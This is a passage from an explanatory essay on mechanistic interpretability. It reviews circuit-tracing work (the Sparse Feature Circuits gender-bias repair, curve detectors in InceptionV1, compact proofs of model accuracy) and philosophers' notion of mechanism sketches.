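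This ranking is useful, but it covers only part of what people mean by a circuit. When Arora and colleagues tested the links as well, they needed about 100,000 of them to keep 80% of the performance. They say even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily. Their method also treats attention as fixed. Working without the transcoder removes the doubt about whether the graph describes the right network, but the graph is still too large to read. Gao's weight-sparse models have circuits small enough to read, but his team had to train new models to get them.

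### Removing gender from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few tests in which people used a traced circuit to fix a problem and then measured the result. They wanted to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong pattern from its training data, without collecting better data.

The classifier predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could label them correctly by detecting gender. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

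To repair it, they estimated how much each SAE feature in the underlying model, Pythia-70M, affected the classifier's accuracy on the training data. This gave a circuit of 67 features. They read each feature's top examples, looked at which words it promoted, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. Many of the 55 concerned gender. They ablated all 55, and in one version also retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

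In the table, a gender score near 50% means the classifier no longer reveals the person's gender. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to a set of named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
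| Ablating 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Ablating the 55 features judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that partial understanding is useful. People who read descriptions did as well as a procedure that used the gender labels, and better on the worst group. After retraining, the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data.

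The circuit's contribution is less obvious. It made the work possible by cutting the features worth reading from many thousands to 67. But the researchers judged each feature separately, from its own record, without needing to know how the features were connected, so a ranked list of influential features would have served just as well. The experiment also did not test a shortlist chosen in a simpler way, such as the features most active on the biographies. The researchers made the judgements themselves, knowing that gender was the problem. Someone who didn't know might have kept more of the wrong features.

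The links mattered more when Marks and colleagues tried to explain how Pythia-70M chooses a verb in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". They traced two paths. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes the matching verb, and the other carries this information past the end of the inserted clause. The circuit for this kind of sentence overlapped heavily with the one for phrases such as "near the cars", so the model treats the two grammatical structures in much the same way, which nobody could have learned from a list of features.

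The researchers limited the circuit to 86 nodes so that it was small enough to label, and it preserved 21% of the model's performance on the task. For example, if ablating everything lowers the model's preference for the right verb by 5 points, the circuit keeps about 1 of those points. Across the four kinds of sentence, they could explain more than half of the performance with fewer than 100 nodes on average, but the circuit they labeled does only a small part of the task.

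### Curve detectors, before and after

We can also compare knowing a feature with knowing its circuit by looking at a case where researchers found the feature first and traced its circuit later. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network.

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons that seemed to respond to curves in particular orientations. They looked at the photographs that activated each neuron and at images generated to activate it as strongly as possible. They also drew curves and rotated them. As a curve turned away from one neuron's preferred angle, that neuron's activity fell and another's rose. The researchers relied mostly on evidence about what activated the neurons to conclude that they detected curves.

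A year later, in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out the curve detectors' algorithm from their weights. Earlier neurons detect short lines and rough curves. Each curve detector has positive connections to the neurons whose lines and curves lie along its preferred curve, and negative connections to those whose curves bend the opposite way. The same pattern of weights recurs across detectors, rotated to match each one's angle. The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to implement this algorithm, and its neurons responded to curves much as the learned ones did.

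The circuit confirmed the earlier description and mainly added an explanation of the selectivity. The tests with rotated curves had shown that a detector does not fire when a curve bends the wrong way. The weights showed that such a curve actively suppresses the detector, which someone would need to know to predict its response to an image containing both kinds of curve. The weights also helped to rule out a hidden second function, since a neuron that also detected something else would need connections to support it.

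Researchers knew these neurons unusually well before they traced the circuit. Curves vary in a few simple ways, such as angle and tightness, so researchers can test a neuron on nearly all of them. They can do the same for two-digit addition. They can't test a deception feature on nearly every case of deception, so its description is more likely to be wrong, and tracing its circuit is likely to correct more.

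### What a proof can measure

In all these cases, someone has to judge whether the circuit explained enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a less subjective measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They measure how much an explanation helps to prove that a model performs well. You can always prove a small model's accuracy by running it on every possible input. An explanation is useful if it allows a shorter proof, or a better guarantee from a proof of the same length.

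A model that receives three whole numbers from 1 to 100 and should return the largest has 100³ = 1,000,000 possible inputs. It might work by giving each number a fixed weight and copying the one with the highest weight. If the weights increase with the numbers, except that 41 has a slightly higher weight than 42, the model wrongly returns 41 when both are present and nothing larger is. This happens on 246 inputs.

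| What the researcher can show | Checks needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the model works | 1,000,000 | 99.975% |
| The order of the three numbers makes no difference | 171,700 | 99.975% |
| The model copies the number with the highest weight | 199 | 99.941% |
| The same, and a number above 42 still wins | 199 | 99.975% |

The 199 checks are 99 comparisons between neighbouring weights and 100 tests that the model copies each number correctly. In the third row, the researcher knows that 41 and 42 are in the wrong order and, to be safe, treats all 594 inputs that contain both as possible errors. In the last row, the researcher notices that the mistake doesn't affect the output when the input contains a larger number, and recovers the exact figure without additional checks. Anyone can calculate the value of each piece of understanding, even in the second row, which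 contains almost no information about the mechanism.

In real models, attention usually blends the numbers instead of picking one, so the others still contribute a little. A proof has to allow for the worst case of anything left unexplained. If the right answer leads by 10 points and three unexplained terms could each subtract up to 4, the proof can't guarantee that it will win, even if the three terms almost never act together. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained error as a central obstacle.

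*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tests 102 ways of proving guarantees about a model's accuracy on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

Later work has used proofs to find weaknesses in published explanations. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Other researchers had explained such networks in two different ways, but neither explanation on its own led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. With a more complete explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in about a third of the time needed to check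 every input.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the networks that add numbers on a clock. Earlier accounts had described the waves going into and out of the processing block, but not how the block turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron adding the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The earlier accounts had identified real features and part of a real circuit, but a proof that relied on them would still have had to test the block case by case.

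This is the clearest evidence that understanding becomes more useful as it becomes more complete, but it is also the evidence furthest from the models people worry about. A proof needs an exact statement of what the model should do, and nobody can write one for "does not deceive its users". In a model with billions of weights, the unexplained terms would also be too large for current explanations to support a useful guarantee.

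### Mechanism sketches

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers of science Machamer, Darden and Craver use the term "mechanism sketch" for an explanation that identifies some of the parts and activities that produce a phenomenon but leaves gaps between them. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver warns that scientists often cover these gaps with filler terms such as "encode", "process" or "inhibit", which name a job without describing how it is done. He also distinguishes accounts of how a mechanism might work from accounts of how it does work.

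A pruned attribution graph fits this description well. "Texas features promote Austin features" is a claim about how the replacement model works, and it is only a guess about the original model until somebody tests it with an intervention. Error nodes are better than filler terms because they mark where a gap is and how large it is. Fixed attention is worse than filler terms, because the graph of the Aunt Sally sentence looks complete even though the most important step is missing. The graph also shows no gap when a cross-layer transcoder skips a step.

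One of Craver's examples is the model of the nerve impulse that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952. Their equations accurately predicted the shape and speed of the impulse from the changing flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know how the membrane let these ions through. Craver argues that, for this part of the process, the equations described what happened without explaining it. Physiologists could still use them to make predictions, but not to identify which molecules in the membrane a drug would have to block.
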